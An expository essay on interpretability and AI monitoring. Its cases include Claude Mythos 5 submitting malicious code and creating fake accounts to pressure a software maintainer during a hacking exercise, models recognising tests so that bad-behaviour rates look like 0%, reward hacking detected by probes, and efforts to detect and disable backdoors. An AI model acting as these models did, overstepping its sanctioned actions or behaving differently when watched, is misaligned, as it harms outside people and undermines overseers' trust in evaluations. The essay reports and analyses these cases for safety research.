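Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Anthropic wanted to know why before releasing the model.

The investigators read NLA descriptions of one exchange that had ended in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model had responded to small cues that the user was a Russian speaker. The word "vodka" in the prompt, though an obvious possible cause, does not seem to explain the switch. "Russian" already appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the investigators changed "vodka" to "champagne".

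They then checked five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. They searched the descriptions for language names and found that the model consistently represented the language it was going to use well before it wrote anything in it. The switches were therefore unlikely to be random slips at the moment of writing.

Guided by the hypothesis, they searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. To predict such a reply, a model has to infer the prompt's original language from traces in the English and then answer in that language. Early versions of Opus 4.6 appeared to be doing this.

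This is a good explanation, and better supported than most, because the descriptions, the edited prompt and the data all agree. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops. The explanation leaves out the mechanism. Nobody had to know which heads or neurons detected a foreign speaker, because the useful answer was in the data. Removing the habit from a finished model without retraining it would require knowing more about the model's parts.

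### A harder case

Anthropic's other investigations in 2026 concerned a more serious incident. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

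The model often wrote that these people were part of the simulation, but it may not have believed it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulated copies and found that the model's justifications for this were often invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

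Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two alignment problems behind this and earlier incidents. Those labels fit the transcripts, but they describe the behaviour more than they explain what inside the model produces it.

Newer Claude models attacked less, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether training improved the models or the models got better at recognising tests. Behaviour alone can't easily settle this, since a well-behaved model and one that recognises a test may do the same thing.

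### Steering vectors and probes

The same problem had come up with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on that model, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0% because the model was recognising the tests. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts how Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

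The true rate in ordinary use could still be different, because the vector removed only part of the model's awareness and altering the activations might itself cause some bad behaviour. But 0% was clearly wrong, and showing this took one pair of prompts and no knowledge of circuits.

Unlike a steering vector, a probe reads a model without changing it. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations labelled, for example, "honest" or "deceptive". The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no compute while a model is running. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes, like the directions in representation engineering, find correlations and not necessarily the variables that the model uses.

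Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes detect this signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Rare behaviour is hard to monitor even with a good probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 1 of every 1,000 actions. A probe catches 95% of the cheating but also flags 1% of honest actions. In 100,000 actions, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 cheating actions and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 11 alarms would be real. A probe like this works well as a first filter before a slower check, but its alarms are too often false to rely on alone.

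Companies already filter in stages using text alone. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This process found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Text alone could work here because unauthorised internet access leaves traces in the transcript, whereas an unspoken intention might not.

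Detecting a behaviour is also much easier than controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction built from the questions behind a well-known Anthropic probe for detecting backdoored models worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

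### Why two laboratories changed course

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds modulo 113, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it was giving up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, say that near-complete understanding still feels "far out of reach", for several reasons:

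- superposition, especially when it extends across layers;
- models that use tools and work over many turns, which makes the process to explain much more complicated;
- the approximation error of learned features, which "shows no signs of going away";
- self-repair, where other components make up for one that researchers remove;
- the cost of inherently interpretable models, which shows no sign of falling far enough for frontier use.

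The team's experience with sparse autoencoders seems to have mattered most. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, and Nanda says he learned little from this work. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team then turned to practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, for example about a model's hidden goal. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, probes and steering vectors worked better.

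The team now ties each project to a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that measures progress toward a larger goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, one proxy task is to suppress that behavior in a current model. The researchers try the simplest method first, and they aim to explore for no more than about two weeks before looking for a way to test what they have found. They admit that a proxy can mislead, since a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every competent liar.

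Part of the post's argument is out of date, because researchers have since found small circuits made of neurons, which don't need the error terms that learned features do. But nobody has done anything comparable for a model working on a task for hours, which is when incidents like the one with Mythos 5 happen. The team claimed only that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on something else, not that full understanding was impossible.

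A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team once aimed mainly to decompose models completely and now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already builds monitors on such translation tools, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

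The change is also a response to how newer models reason. Much current monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, overseers will have to rely more on activations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

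Neither laboratory has moved to global explanation of the kind that loss curves and scaling laws provide. Lindsey describes some of the new work as studying a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. The team still does basic science alongside the monitoring and investigations.

### The case for continuing detailed work

Some readers of DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought it gave up too much. One commenter argues that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important science, and that Newton could not have planned mechanics around its uses, least of all with a ten-year deadline. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the danger from AI should usually prefer them. The disagreement is partly about AI risk, because someone who thinks that only a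 deep theory of intelligence will make AI safe has little reason to settle for a better probe.

The forum post on the pragmatic trap raises a more practical objection. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if it has to outperform less demanding methods at every task, only the work that does so will survive, whether or not it improves our understanding.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, maintains that full understanding is still worth pursuing. It points to progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful, and argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford adds that these systems are human-made, closed and deterministic. They ought therefore to be easier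 to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. The studies of the 6502 microprocessor make this argument less reassuring, because their investigators also had complete access to the system.

A better argument is that detailed work sometimes gives an answer that a probe could not. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

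The model might have forgotten the answer or deliberately chosen the wrong one. The researchers traced how features interact in the attention heads and found that features for detecting harm combined with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct option. Weakening the refusal feature raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to 120, which brought accuracy back to 93%. A probe might have shown that the model still represented the right answer, but not what kept the model from using it. Local methods have usually done best on narrow questions about small, artificial tasks like this one.

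Anthropic also continues to study individual weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, and one obstacle to it. Features that overlap in the residual stream can seem connected when they are unrelated. In the pentagon of five features, neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.31. If one part of a model writes a feature with strength 10 and a later part reads its neighbour, the weights show a connection of 3.1, even if the two features never occur in the same text. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored each such connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. If researchers could reliably remove the useless connections, the remaining weights would be much easier to read.

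AI agents may also reduce the human effort that detailed work requires. Cammarata wants them to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people could not manage, and agents already write the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues use. These descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which also have most of the influence on later parts of the model. They therefore suit someone who wants to know what a model usually does. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would also want to know what effect the weaker activations can have together.
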